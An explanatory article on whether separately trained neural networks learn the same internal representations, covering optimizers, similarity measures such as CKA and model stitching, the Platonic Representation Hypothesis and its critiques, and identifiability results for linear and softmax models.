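# Does gradient descent make independently trained neural networks learn the same things?

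## What could make separately trained networks alike?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. An input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, passes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights and then usually applies a simple nonlinear function to each result, such as replacing negative values with zero. The units that hold these results are called neurons. The last layer's results are the network's output, such as one score for each animal the photograph might show. The weights start out random, and a training procedure adjusts them until the outputs fit a collection of examples.

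Two copies of a network trained from different random starting weights will end up with different final weights, even if both do the task equally well. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, asked whether such networks learn largely the same features or radically different ones that happen to perform alike. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, called the two extremes the "snowflakes" scenario, in which every network has its own incompatible internals, and the "Anna Karenina" scenario, in which all successful networks are alike inside, as all happy families are in Tolstoy's line. In practice, separately trained networks often have a good deal in common, and this could have more than one cause.

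### How training moves the weights

The loss is a single number that measures how badly the network's outputs fit the examples. Its gradient lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased a little. Gradient descent moves all the weights a small step the opposite way, and repeats:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ is all the weights together, L is the loss and η is the step size, or learning rate. As the steps shrink toward zero, the path becomes a smooth curve called gradient flow, which is much easier to analyse.

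Practitioners rarely use the rule in this plain form. Computing the gradient over every example at every step takes too much computation, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from a small random batch. Adam, another optimizer (a rule for updating the weights), also keeps running averages of each weight's recent gradients, m, and of their squares, v. It moves the weight by roughly ηm/√v, so a weight with consistently tiny gradients moves about as far as one with consistently large gradients.

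Muon, a newer optimizer, does something comparable for whole matrices. It takes a running average M of a weight matrix's gradients and factors it as M = UΣVᵀ, where U and V give directions and Σ gives the amount of change along each. Then it throws Σ away and applies W ← W − ηUVᵀ, so every direction gets a step of the same size. (Real implementations approximate UVᵀ with a few matrix multiplications.)

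The random choices in a training run all come from one number, the seed, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the batches. "Separately trained" means, at minimum, trained from different seeds.

Usually a great many settings of the weights fit the examples, so the seed can affect which one training finds. The set of all settings that reach the lowest possible loss is called the solution manifold. In a network with two layers, one weight in each and no nonlinearity, the output is f(x) = w₂w₁x. If the examples require the output to equal the input, any pair with w₁w₂ = 1 fits perfectly, including (1, 1), (2, ½) and (10, 1/10).

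This toy model is a deep linear network, which multiplies its input by a series of weight matrices with no nonlinear step between them, f(x) = W_L⋯W₂W₁x. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) explains that theorists like such networks because the output is linear in the input but nonlinear in the weights. Training therefore keeps many of the behaviours of real deep learning, while the mathematics can often still be solved exactly.

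### Function, representations and mechanism

The three solutions to the toy problem compute the same function, but the value in the middle is x in one, 2x in another and 10x in the third. A layer's representation is the list of numbers (activations) it produces for each input, so the three solutions have different representations.

Two networks can match at separate levels. They share a function if they give the same outputs for the same inputs. They share representations if their layers produce the same activations, though "the same" needs careful definition here. They share a mechanism if they get from input to output by the same steps. Two procedures can compute the same function by different mechanisms. For example, one can check whether 9 divides 4,158 by doing the division, or by adding the digits and checking whether 9 divides the sum, 18. Both procedures give the same answer as each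 other for every whole number, but they use different steps.

Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, point out that if two networks' outputs differ, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole difference. Matching outputs are much weaker evidence that representations match, because different representations can produce the same outputs. The outputs may also match only on some inputs. Two classifiers give the same label to every input they both classify correctly, so they can agree on easy test inputs and still differ on unusual ones.

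Similar representations also don't guarantee similar mechanisms, because a layer can carry information that no later layer uses. For example, two networks might both record the colour and shape of an object, and so have closely matching representations, while one sorts objects by colour and the other by shape.

### The same up to what?

Neurons within a layer have no natural order. If you shuffle them along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the network still computes the same function, as Li and colleagues note. A layer of 100 neurons has more than 10¹⁵⁷ such orderings, so it makes no sense to compare the fifth neuron of one network with the fifth neuron of another.

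Larger changes can also leave a network's output unchanged. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) shows that if a layer's activations are multiplied by any invertible matrix A and the next layer's weights by A⁻¹, the two changes cancel. Rotating the representation is a special case. In a deep linear network, the result is another network of the same design, since W₂W₁ = (W₂A⁻¹)(AW₁). In a nonlinear network, the next layer can still undo a rotation, but the layer being rotated may be unable to produce the rotated activations, for instance if its nonlinearity never outputs a negative number. So while reordering neurons is an exact symmetry of ordinary layers, treating rotated representations as the same is partly a decision about what counts as a real difference.

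Some earlier measures of similarity ignored every invertible linear change to a layer's representation, because the next layer could reverse it. Kornblith and colleagues argue that such measures ignore too much. They prove that once a layer has at least as many neurons as there are test inputs, any such measure gives the same score to all representations, barring degenerate cases. They add that linear changes affect training. Gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which its inputs vary most, so stretching a direction changes how fast the network learns along it.

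Rotations are different. If the starting weights come from a distribution with no favoured direction, such as independent Gaussian draws, then training on rotated activations produces the same distribution of training paths. (That argument suits plain gradient descent. Adam rescales each weight separately, which does favour the coordinate axes.)

### Four ways to compare representations

Feed the same n inputs to two networks and record the activations of one layer in each, as matrices X and Y with one row per input. The similarity matrix XXᵀ is the n-by-n table of inner products between the rows of X. It shows which inputs produce similar activations, but not which neurons produced them. If U is a rotation, then (XU)(XU)ᵀ = XUUᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ, so rotating the representation does not change the table. XXᵀ and YYᵀ are the same size even if the two layers have different widths.

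Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced for this purpose, compares two such tables. After subtracting each neuron's average activation, one computes

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. This equals the cosine of the angle between the two similarity matrices, if one writes each out as a single long list of numbers. It runs from 0 to 1.

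Every pair of inputs contributes to CKA, even if the two inputs are unrelated. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, doubt that the exact similarity between an orange and Bill Gates matters much, and they prefer a measure based on mutual nearest neighbours. For each input, this measure finds the k closest other inputs in each network and calculates the fraction that the two sets share. The score is the average of this fraction over all n inputs. It is 1 when the neighbourhoods are identical and about k/(n − 1) by chance when the representations are unrelated, which is roughly 0.01 for 10 neighbours among 1,000 inputs.

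Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's representation. Researchers connect the front layers of network A to the back layers of network B through a simple joining layer, and train only that layer. The stitching penalty is the stitched network's loss minus B's loss. Bansal and colleagues stress that the joining layer must be weak, typically linear, or it could learn to turn any representation into any other. They also observe that stitching ignores information B doesn't use. Adding a thousand columns of random noise to A's representation would lower CKA, but the joining layer could discard them.

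| Measure | Changes it ignores | Changes it registers |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity matrix | Reordering, rotation, reflection | Rescaling, shifting, stretching one direction |
| CKA | Reordering, rotation, reflection, uniform rescaling, shifting every activation vector equally | Stretching one direction |
| Mutual nearest neighbours (by angle) | Reordering, rotation, reflection, uniform rescaling, anything that leaves the neighbour sets intact | Changes to who is near whom |
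| Stitching | Whatever the joining layer can undo; information the back network does not use | Loss of information the back network needs |

None of these measures directly identifies the mechanism a network uses, and stitching can wrongly suggest that two networks share one. In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) argue that networks relying on different cues can still stitch together, because the usual test checks only whether the combined network gives the right answer. It does not check whether, when the front network treats two inputs as identical, the back network would too.

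The scores also need a baseline. According to *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), the networks' width and depth can systematically bias raw scores. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) ties the CKA baseline to effective dimension, roughly the number of directions in which a representation varies substantially, rather than to the number of neurons. A common remedy is to shuffle how inputs are paired between the two networks, recompute the score, and subtract the result from the original.

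### The candidate causes

Simon and colleagues divide a deep learning system into architecture, data, task and learning rule, and count the random starting weights as part of the learning rule. For this question, it is more useful to group the distribution of starting weights with the architecture, because its effects can be separated from the optimizer's. One can draw weights from that distribution repeatedly, without any gradient steps, until a draw fits the training examples. Anything that networks found this way have in common cannot come from the optimizer. The four possible sources of similarity are then the architecture with its distribution of starting weights, the data, the task, and the rest of the learning rule.

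The training data might make the networks alike. Huh and colleagues argue that each added example or task is another constraint, so fewer representations can satisfy them all. The training objective might matter separately, since labelling photographs and filling in their missing patches could require different features from the same images. The objective also includes any explicit penalty in the loss, such as weight decay, which pulls the weights toward zero.

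Architecture, with its distribution of starting weights, makes some functions likelier than others before training begins. A convolutional network, for example, applies the same small filter at every position in an image, so it treats a pattern in one corner much as it treats the same pattern in another. Huh and colleagues add that larger networks, having more functions within reach, should more often include the best one and so converge on it. The remaining candidate is the optimizer. (The seed itself is no candidate, since it is what differs between the two runs.)

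Inductive bias is a learning system's preference, from any source, for some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Implicit bias is the part of inductive bias that comes from the optimizer and is not written into the loss. Weight decay and convolutional filters therefore contribute inductive bias but not implicit bias. Huh and colleagues propose a "simplicity bias" as a cause of convergence. They distinguish explicit penalties from a built-in tendency of deep networks toward simple fits, but that tendency could come from the architecture, the optimizer or both, so it is unclear how much of it is implicit bias.

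### When a factor explains the likeness

When two networks trained from different seeds have matching representations, a factor explains the match if changing that factor alone breaks it. Changing several factors at once doesn't show which one is responsible. If one network learned from photographs with SGD and another with a different architecture learned from text with Adam, a mismatch could come from the data, the optimizer or the architecture.

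The similarity may have more than one cause. If changing the data removes it and changing the optimizer also removes it, both were necessary, and it would be meaningless to credit 60% of the similarity to the data and 40% to the optimizer. Alternatively, the data might be enough to produce the similarity with any optimizer, and the optimizer's bias toward certain solutions might also be enough when the data constrain the solution less. This case is easier to misread because the similarity remains when either one is changed, so someone who tested them one at a time might wrongly conclude that neither had any influence.

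The choice of replacement also matters. SGD and Adam both use gradients, so a match that survives a switch from one to the other may still depend on something they have in common. Guess and check is a stricter test because it doesn't use gradients at all. The experimenter also has to choose whether to change the optimizer in both networks or only one. Two networks trained with the same optimizer might match, whether it is SGD or Adam, while an SGD network and an Adam network do not. Either optimizer would then be enough to produce a match, but what the matching networks have in common would depend on which one was used.

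An implicit bias explains the likeness only if it also leads to the same solution from most starting points, and even a strong bias may not. For example, an optimizer that always stopped at the fitting solution closest to its starting point would have a strong bias, but it would keep separately trained networks apart because they start in different places. In the two-weight network, each run would end at its own point on the curve w₁w₂ = 1, with its own scale for the value in the middle. CKA ignores scale, so any two of those runs would still get a perfect score.

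## How similar are separately trained networks?

### Matching neurons across seeds

Li and colleagues trained four copies of a network based on AlexNet, an image classifier with five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. Each copy started from different random weights and was trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. Their accuracies ranged from 58.65% to 58.84%. The researchers then recorded each neuron's activations over the ImageNet validation images and correlated them with those of every neuron in the same layer of another copy.

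The neurons of the two networks were paired in two ways. The looser method matched each neuron in the first network with the most correlated neuron in the second, even if that neuron was already matched. The stricter method required one-to-one pairs and maximised their total correlation. In the first layer, the best pairs correlated almost perfectly and the worst at about 0.3.

From the third layer on, most neurons had no partner with a correlation above 0.5, even under the looser method. The share without one was 17% in the first layer, 37% in the second, 63% in the third, 92% in the fourth and 75% in the fifth. Correlation can miss nonlinear relationships, so Li and colleagues repeated the matching with mutual information, which detects them, and got similar results.

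A neuron without a partner may still carry information that the other network has. If one network uses six neurons to represent faces and another uses five, for example, one-to-one pairing leaves one neuron without a partner. To test for this, Li and colleagues predicted each neuron's activation from a weighted sum of the other network's neurons, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. On average, about five neurons were enough in the first layer and two or three in the second, with a modest loss of accuracy. They concluded that the networks learn the same small subspaces but divide them among neurons differently.

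That conclusion is well supported only for the first two layers. In the other three, the predictions were poor even without the penalty, and Li and colleagues did not know whether the representations differed or the fitting procedure had failed.

### Swapping layers between networks

Bansal and colleagues got a more uniform result with stitching. They trained two networks from different seeds on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, for each of several architectures, including narrow, wide and very deep convolutional networks and a vision transformer. Then they replaced the first layer of one network with the first layer of the other, then the first two layers, and so on, each time training only a new layer that joined the two parts. Wherever they joined the networks, the error rate rose by no more than about 3 percentage points. The result was similar when the two networks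 had learned from separate sets of images.

To test whether the joining layer alone could explain the stitched networks' performance, the researchers also joined the early layers of an untrained network to the later layers of a trained one. This network performed much worse than the intact trained network, especially when the cut was late in the network. The trained early layers therefore supplied something that random layers and a linear joining layer could not.

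Stitching worked in late layers, where Li and colleagues had found few matching neurons. The two results do not strictly conflict, because they came from different networks and datasets. Stitching is also the more lenient test, since it ignores information that the back half does not use. In some layers, networks that differ only in their seeds can have a CKA near zero and still stitch with little loss.

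Bansal and colleagues also varied the training task. Networks trained on ImageNet without labels, and given only a simple classifier at the end, could be stitched to ordinary supervised networks with at most about 5 percentage points of extra error. On CIFAR-10, a network trained only to tell animals from objects had early layers about as useful as those of a network trained on all ten classes, but its later layers were worse. When every training label was random, even the early layers were worse.

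They conjecture that almost all the solutions SGD reaches on natural data can be stitched together, and they see this as evidence of SGD's implicit bias. They argue that networks that fit the data perfectly could classify it by quite different internal means, yet SGD keeps finding compatible ones. But the two networks in each seed comparison shared an architecture, a kind of data and an optimizer. Without networks found by another method, the experiment cannot show whether SGD selects compatible solutions or whether most good solutions are compatible anyway.

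### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh and colleagues made the much bolder claim that networks with different architectures, objectives and even types of data are converging on a shared representation of the world, which they named after Plato's ideal forms.

In their first experiment, they grouped 78 vision models by how many tasks in a standard benchmark each could do well, then measured mutual nearest neighbours within each group on photographs of places. The more capable models resembled one another more closely than the weaker ones did.

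The second experiment compared vision models with language models, which learn to predict text. Because the two kinds of model take different inputs, Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, giving the images to the vision model and the captions to the language model. If the two models represent the data similarly, images that are neighbours in the vision model should have captions that are neighbours in the language model. For each pair of models, the researchers compared the ten nearest neighbours of each image with those of its caption, and kept the score of the best-matching pair of layers.

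Language models that predicted text better also matched the vision models better, in a roughly linear relationship. The highest matching score was only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is mostly noise or a large real difference.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" attributes the convergence to the three causes already described: training on many tasks, large capacity, and a bias toward simple fits, which it proposes is stronger in larger models. Its experiments did not isolate any of the three, because the models differed in size, data, objective and architecture at the same time.

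Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for what the shared representation might be. Imagine a network that sees pairs of observations and learns to tell whether they occurred close together in time. At the lowest possible loss, the inner product of two representations is, up to a constant,

log [ P(x, y) / (P(x)P(y)) ]

This measures how much more often x and y occur together than they would by chance. If every event had exactly one image and exactly one caption, this quantity would be the same for images as for captions, and both networks would learn the same similarity matrix. This argument is about the minimum of the loss, so it would hold for any optimizer that reached it. But real captions leave out much of what an image shows. Consistent with this, Huh and colleagues found that longer and more detailed captions gave higher alignment. Some ideas, such as a belief in free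 speech, are also hard to show in an image.

### Correcting for size

Part of the rise in measured similarity with model size may come from the width and depth biases mentioned earlier. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić) explains how these biases arise and how to correct for them.

Width matters because unrelated representations still have a CKA above zero, by an amount that grows roughly as d/n, where d is the number of neurons and n the number of inputs. This comparison used 1,024 inputs, and d/n reached 8 in the widest layers. Width affects neighbour overlap much less, because the overlap expected by chance does not depend on width.

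Deeper models can score as more similar by chance. Researchers often don't know which layers should correspond, so they compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers and two 40-layer models have 1,600, so the highest chance score will tend to be higher for the deeper models.

The proposed correction handles both problems together:

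1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the maximum, as before.
2. Shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to their images, using the same shuffle for every layer of the language model. Recompute all the scores and again keep the maximum.
3. Repeat the shuffle a few hundred times.
4. Find the threshold τ that marks the top 5% of all these maxima, counting the real one among them.
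5. Report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), where s is the real maximum, or zero if s is below τ.

For example, a CKA of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes 0.20. A perfect score stays at 1. Each shuffle repeats the search over layers, so the threshold includes any advantage the search gives.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that is sensitive only to inputs very close together showed no alignment after calibration. They concluded that models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours are.

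### Neighbours or distances?

That comparison changes two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA covers every pair of inputs and depends on the exact values. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate these differences with a global measure that ignores exact distances. The measure uses the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that joins all the inputs into one connected network. The tree for 1,024 inputs has 1,023 links, and the score is the fraction of links that two models' trees share.

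After calibration, all 204 model pairs shared more links than chance would predict, and larger models generally shared more. In a further test, You and colleagues gave each shared link less weight the more its length differed between the two models. When a mismatch of about 10% cut a link's weight to roughly a third, 39% of the local agreement and 35% of the global agreement remained. When a 1% mismatch cut it that much, less than 6% of either remained. The upward trend with model size also flattened out, which is more informative than the lower scores because stricter weighting has to lower them.

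The tree result mostly repeats the neighbour result, so it may be weaker evidence of shared global structure than it seems. *From Plato to Aristotle* points out that every minimum spanning tree must contain the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, since that is the shortest link that reaches it. In the vision and language models tested there, these links made up about 88% of the links the trees shared. The other links still overlapped more than chance would predict, but this overlap had no established trend with model size.

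The same paper questions whether calibration showed that global similarity stops growing. The threshold for CKA depends mainly on the layers with the highest chance score, which may not be the layers where the two models match best. If that chance score rises quickly with model size, calibration can turn a rising trend into a falling one. Calibration changed the correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85 in the LLaMA-1 family of language models, but only from 0.93 to 0.89 in the Pythia family. When the researchers fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, calibration did not change the direction of the trend in any of four families.

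Huh and colleagues clipped extreme activations before comparing models. Without clipping, the middle-layer trend in another family, BLOOMZ, reversed for neighbour overlap as well as CKA, from 0.84 to −0.92 and from 0.70 to −1.00 respectively. The claim that larger models are more alike therefore depends a good deal on how researchers process the activations.

### Larger evaluation sets

With only 1,024 images, the nearest neighbour of a photograph of a car may be the only other vehicle in the set. Two models can then pick the same neighbour because the set contains no better match. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested much larger collections. The overlap between a vision model's ten nearest neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 with 1,024 image–caption pairs to 0.008 with 15 million. In a large collection, a vision model might find another car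 in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption naming the same make of car.

The score stayed roughly stable as the collection grew when the number of neighbours was kept at 1% of its size. Koepke and colleagues concluded that vision and language models share broad categories but organise the details within them differently. They also found that the improvement from using more capable language models levels off among recent ones.

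Some of the fall comes from the change in scale. Ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1% of a collection of 1,024 but less than a millionth of a collection of 15 million, so matching them is much harder in the larger collection. But two identical representations would have the same neighbours at any size, and some pairs of models do much better than others. *From Plato to Aristotle* measured how quickly the overlap of ten neighbours falls as the evaluation set grows from 256 images to 16,384, a factor of 64. If overlap is proportional to n^s, where n is the number of images, the exponent s gives the rate, and the last column below is calculated from s.

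| Models compared | Median exponent s | Overlap left after a 64-fold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Vision model and language model | −0.57 | About 9% |
| Two vision models | −0.21 | About 42% |
| Two Pythia language models, different seeds | −0.01 | About 96% |
| Chance | −1.00 | About 2% |

The Pythia models had the same architecture and training data and differed only in their random seeds. Their agreement hardly weakened as the test became finer, though there were only four pairs, all of one model size. The disappointing results for vision and language models therefore provide little evidence about how similar two runs of the same training procedure are.

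### Untrained networks can look alike too

A high score between two trained networks doesn't show that training made them alike. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 14 language models from several families on 800 questions in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. The average CKA was 0.612 between trained models and 0.864 between untrained, randomly initialised ones. Neighbour overlap was also lower for trained models, at 0.435 compared with 0.592 for untrained ones.

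Usama and Chang conclude that much of the measured similarity comes from architecture. They think the models start out similar because all of them are transformers, and that training then makes them less similar.

Untrained models do group the questions in similar ways. Raw CKA is most inflated when layers have more neurons than there are questions, as these models' layers do. But inflation can't explain a neighbour overlap of 0.592, because the chance level with five neighbours among 800 questions is below 0.01.

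The similarity between untrained models may be fairly trivial. Random layers tend to keep similar inputs similar, and the questions came from four benchmarks with different formats. Two untrained models could therefore both place questions with similar wording or length close together without representing their meaning. The similarity would then come from the inputs as well as the architecture, and it might not be the same kind that trained networks have.

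The overall average CKA of 0.612 for trained models is also hard to interpret, so it is too early to say that training makes language models less alike. Usama and Chang report trained averages of 0.944 in the middle layers, 0.917 in the deep layers and 0.000 in the embedding layer, which turns pieces of text into vectors before any other processing. The middle-layer figure is higher than the one for untrained models. If the overall average includes the embedding layer, that layer could account for much of the apparent drop.

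The stitching control is more informative about what training adds. If trained networks shared only what random networks share, an untrained front would have worked nearly as well as a trained one, but it did not. Raw similarity scores can't be used to separate the effect of training from what random networks already share, so they need an untrained comparison as well as a shuffled one.

Similarity between trained models varies with the layer and the question. Usama and Chang divided each model at the first layer from which a simple classifier could predict whether the model would answer correctly. Average CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. The models were more alike on questions that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on questions that most got right (0.830), although the pattern was reversed for mathematics. A high score can therefore reflect how models encode a question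 more than how they answer it.

### Which similarities need a cause?

The evidence for similarity is strongest for networks that differ only in their random seeds. Their early layers contain many of the same features, at least in image classifiers. Their layers are also largely interchangeable after a linear adjustment. Random weights cannot explain this, because untrained layers are not interchangeable in the same way. The Pythia result suggests that language models trained from different seeds also share fine detail, though this evidence rests on much less data. Any explanation must also account for the differences, since individual neurons in the middle layers often have no counterpart in another network.

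Vision and language models are similar in a weaker sense: they group roughly the same things together. This similarity is well above chance and remains after calibration, so it also needs an explanation. Identical training data can't be the cause, and the cause may differ from whatever makes networks trained from different random seeds similar.

The clearest finding to explain is that two training runs starting from different random weights learn representations that a linear map can make interchangeable. The evidence that all large models are converging on a single representation is not yet strong enough to need an explanation. Whether representations become more similar as models grow depends on the layers, the preprocessing and the choice of models, and exact distances between representations match poorly across vision and language.

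## Does fitting the same data already force the same representations?

The simplest explanation for why two training runs learn interchangeable representations would be that the data and the loss permit only one kind, so any method that fit the data would arrive at it, not just gradient descent. Testing this means examining all the solutions that fit, including ones that no optimizer would reach, but for most networks nobody can list them. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, listed them for a two-layer linear network, which is about the smallest network that has a hidden representation.

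### All the solutions of a small network

The network computes W₂W₁x, and its hidden representation of an input x is W₁x. The loss is the mean squared error. Braun and colleagues assume that the hidden layer has at least as many neurons as the input or the output, whichever is smaller. All networks that reach the lowest loss then give the same outputs on the training inputs, but their W₁ and W₂ can differ, because W₂ can undo any invertible linear change to the hidden layer.

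Suppose a network with two hidden neurons has to return each of two inputs, (1, 0) and (0, 1), unchanged. Setting W₁ = Q and W₂ = Q⁻¹ does this perfectly for every invertible Q, and the similarity matrix is QᵀQ. If Q is the identity, so is the similarity matrix, and the two representations have length 1 and lie at right angles. If Q = diag(10, 0.1), the output is the same, but the similarity matrix becomes diag(100, 0.01) and one representation is a hundred times as long as the other. Other choices of Q also change the angle. If W₁ sends the inputs to (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), their representations point in almost the same direction, with a cosine of 0.995, and W₂ still maps them back to the original inputs.

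Braun and colleagues give an exact formula for the whole solution manifold and identify three regions of it, each of which minimises a further quantity. In the table, H stands for the hidden activations on all the training inputs, and ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

| Region | What is as small as possible | Similarity matrix |
|---|---|---|
| General solutions | The loss only | Almost anything |
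| Least-squares | The loss, then ‖W₂W₁‖² | Almost anything |
| Minimum representation-norm | The loss, then ‖H‖² + ‖W₂‖² | Unique |
| Minimum weight-norm | The loss, then ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² | Unique |

Least-squares solutions output zero along any input direction that never occurs in the training data, while general solutions can produce any output there. This difference does not affect the training inputs, so both regions have the same freedom in how they represent those inputs. In the two minimum-norm regions, those representations can only be rotated or reflected, which does not change the similarity matrix.

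The worked example shows why a small norm removes the rest. Stretching a hidden direction by a factor a contributes a² to ‖W₁‖² and 1/a² to ‖W₂‖², and the sum is smallest at a = 1. The identity solution has a total of 4, and the solution with Q = diag(10, 0.1) has a total of 200.02. Only the identity and its rotations and reflections reach the minimum. (The two minimum-norm regions coincide here because the inputs are uncorrelated and equally large. In general they have different similarity matrices.)

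For a less trivial task, Braun and colleagues used 16 items arranged in a tree. A pea, for instance, is alive, a plant and a vegetable. The network received a random vector for each item and had to output the item's place in the tree. One perfect solution had hidden activations that formed a picture of an elephant, and its similarity matrix was unrelated to the tree. In the minimum representation-norm solution, items closer together in the tree had more similar representations. The minimum weight-norm solution reflected both the tree and the chance similarities between the random input vectors.

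So for this network, fitting the same data does not force the same representations. The data and the loss together barely constrain the similarity matrix, and something else must determine it.

Similar representations are also poor evidence here that two networks compute the same function. Braun and colleagues took random walks along the solution manifold and used linear regression to measure how well one network's hidden activations predicted another's. The score depended mainly on which regions of the manifold the two networks were in, and much less on whether they computed the same function.

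The same algebra explains why stitching works in linear networks. In the worked example, the joining layer Q_B·Q_A⁻¹ connects the front of any solution A to the back of any solution B without loss. More generally, in a two-layer linear network the joining layer can compute A's output and then produce the hidden activations that B needs for that output. Stitching therefore succeeds whenever both networks fit the data, and it would work just as well for the elephant. A similar method works at the last hidden layer of a nonlinear classifier, provided its final weights can produce every combination of class scores. It doesn't work at earlier layers, where the rest of network B is nonlinear, so Bansal and colleagues' success in stitching early and middle layers still needs explaining.

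### Do some solutions work better than others?

Networks might still learn representations that reflect the task because such representations are useful. Braun and colleagues examined three possible benefits.

Performing well on new data does not require networks to share the same representations. In a two-layer linear network, the error on any new input depends only on the product W₂W₁, so solutions with the same product generalise equally well, however much their hidden representations differ. Resistance to input noise does not require shared representations either. Random noise of variance σ² adds (σ²/2)‖W₂W₁‖² to the expected loss, which also depends only on the product. This favours least-squares solutions, but these can have almost any hidden-layer similarity matrix.

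Noise in the weights is different because the hidden activations H multiply any error in W₂, and W₂ multiplies any error in W₁, so large values in H or W₂ increase the damage. With the two noise levels suitably scaled, the expected loss is a constant plus a term proportional to ‖H‖² + ‖W₂‖². The minimum representation-norm solutions minimise this sum, so they alone are the most robust to weight noise. In the worked example, the sum is 4 for the identity and 200.02 for the stretched version, so the stretched network is far more sensitive to weight noise even though it computes the same function.

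This result identifies which solutions are most robust to noise in the weights. It doesn't involve a training procedure, so it doesn't establish whether the noise in SGD leads training to those solutions.

### Nonlinear networks

Nobody has fully described the solution manifold for nonlinear networks, so Braun and colleagues used simulations. They trained a network with 1,024 hidden neurons on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The neurons were ReLUs, which replace negative values with zero. They then adjusted the weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 training images together formed a picture of two elephants, while every training image kept its predicted label.

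Keeping the labels is a loose requirement, since the scores behind them can move. Braun and colleagues therefore also tried changes that leave the outputs on the training images exactly as they were:

- multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number
- adding neurons whose outgoing weights are zero
- duplicating neurons and halving the outgoing weights of each copy
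- altering input weights that have no effect on the training images, such as those for pixels that are always blank

These changes were enough to produce a similarity matrix that no longer reflected the task. The noise results also carried over. Across eight random initialisations, noise in the images hurt only the networks with altered input weights. Noise in the weights hurt the networks with rescaled, useless or duplicated neurons, though duplication did less harm because the noise in the copies partly averaged out. With almost no noise, none of the changes raised the test error.

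ReLU networks have less freedom than linear ones to change their hidden layers without changing the function they compute. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) proves that if two networks of the same design have generic weights and compute the same function, then their hidden layers are the same up to reordering the neurons and rescaling each by a positive factor. "Generic" rules out special cases such as neurons with no outgoing weights. Fitting the same data still doesn't force the same representations, because a finite training set doesn't determine the function on every possible input, and rescaling neurons by different amounts changes the similarity matrix.

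### When equal outputs do fix the final layer

A representation is identifiable if the data and the objective determine it up to a stated class of transformations. In *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) proved that the final representation in a large family of models is identifiable up to an invertible linear map.

Models in this family choose among a set of possible answers y, such as class labels or the next word. The network turns the input into a final representation f(x), which is a list of M numbers, and it also has a vector g(y) of the same length for each answer. The probability of an answer is

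p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

where the sum runs over all the possible answers y′. Ordinary classifiers and GPT-style language models both have this form. Now take two such models, with representations f₁ and f₂, that assign the same probability to every answer for every input. The proof takes four steps.

1. Pick two answers, a and b. Both models give the same ratio p(a | x)/p(b | x), and in this ratio the denominators cancel.
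2. Take logarithms. This leaves (g₁(a) − g₁(b))·f₁(x) = (g₂(a) − g₂(b))·f₂(x).
3. Do this for M pairs of answers, and collect the difference vectors as the columns of two square matrices, L₁ and L₂. Then L₁ᵀf₁(x) = L₂ᵀf₂(x).
4. If both matrices are invertible, f₁(x) = A f₂(x), where A = (L₁ᵀ)⁻¹L₂ᵀ. The matrix A is the same for every input.

This argument doesn't depend on the optimizer and barely depends on the architecture. The two networks can have different numbers and kinds of layers, as long as their final representations have the same length.

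The fourth step depends on a "diversity condition", which requires M pairs of answers whose difference vectors point in independent directions. That takes at least M + 1 answers. Language models meet it easily, since GPT-2 chooses among about 50,000 word pieces and the final representation of its smallest version has 768 numbers. A classifier with ten classes meets it only if its final representation has nine numbers or fewer. Most classifiers have hundreds, so the theorem doesn't cover the typical CIFAR-10 network. In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) dropped the diversity condition for language models and got a somewhat weaker result. Under suitable conditions, if one model has a linear property, so does every other model with the same output probabilities. One such property is that the step from "easy" to "easiest" runs parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest".

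Other objectives constrain their solutions less. For example, some self-supervised methods train a network to give matching representations to two views of the same scene. *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* (2026) considers an idealised version in which each view reveals everything about the scene. In that case, two networks can both reach the lowest possible loss with completely unrelated representations.

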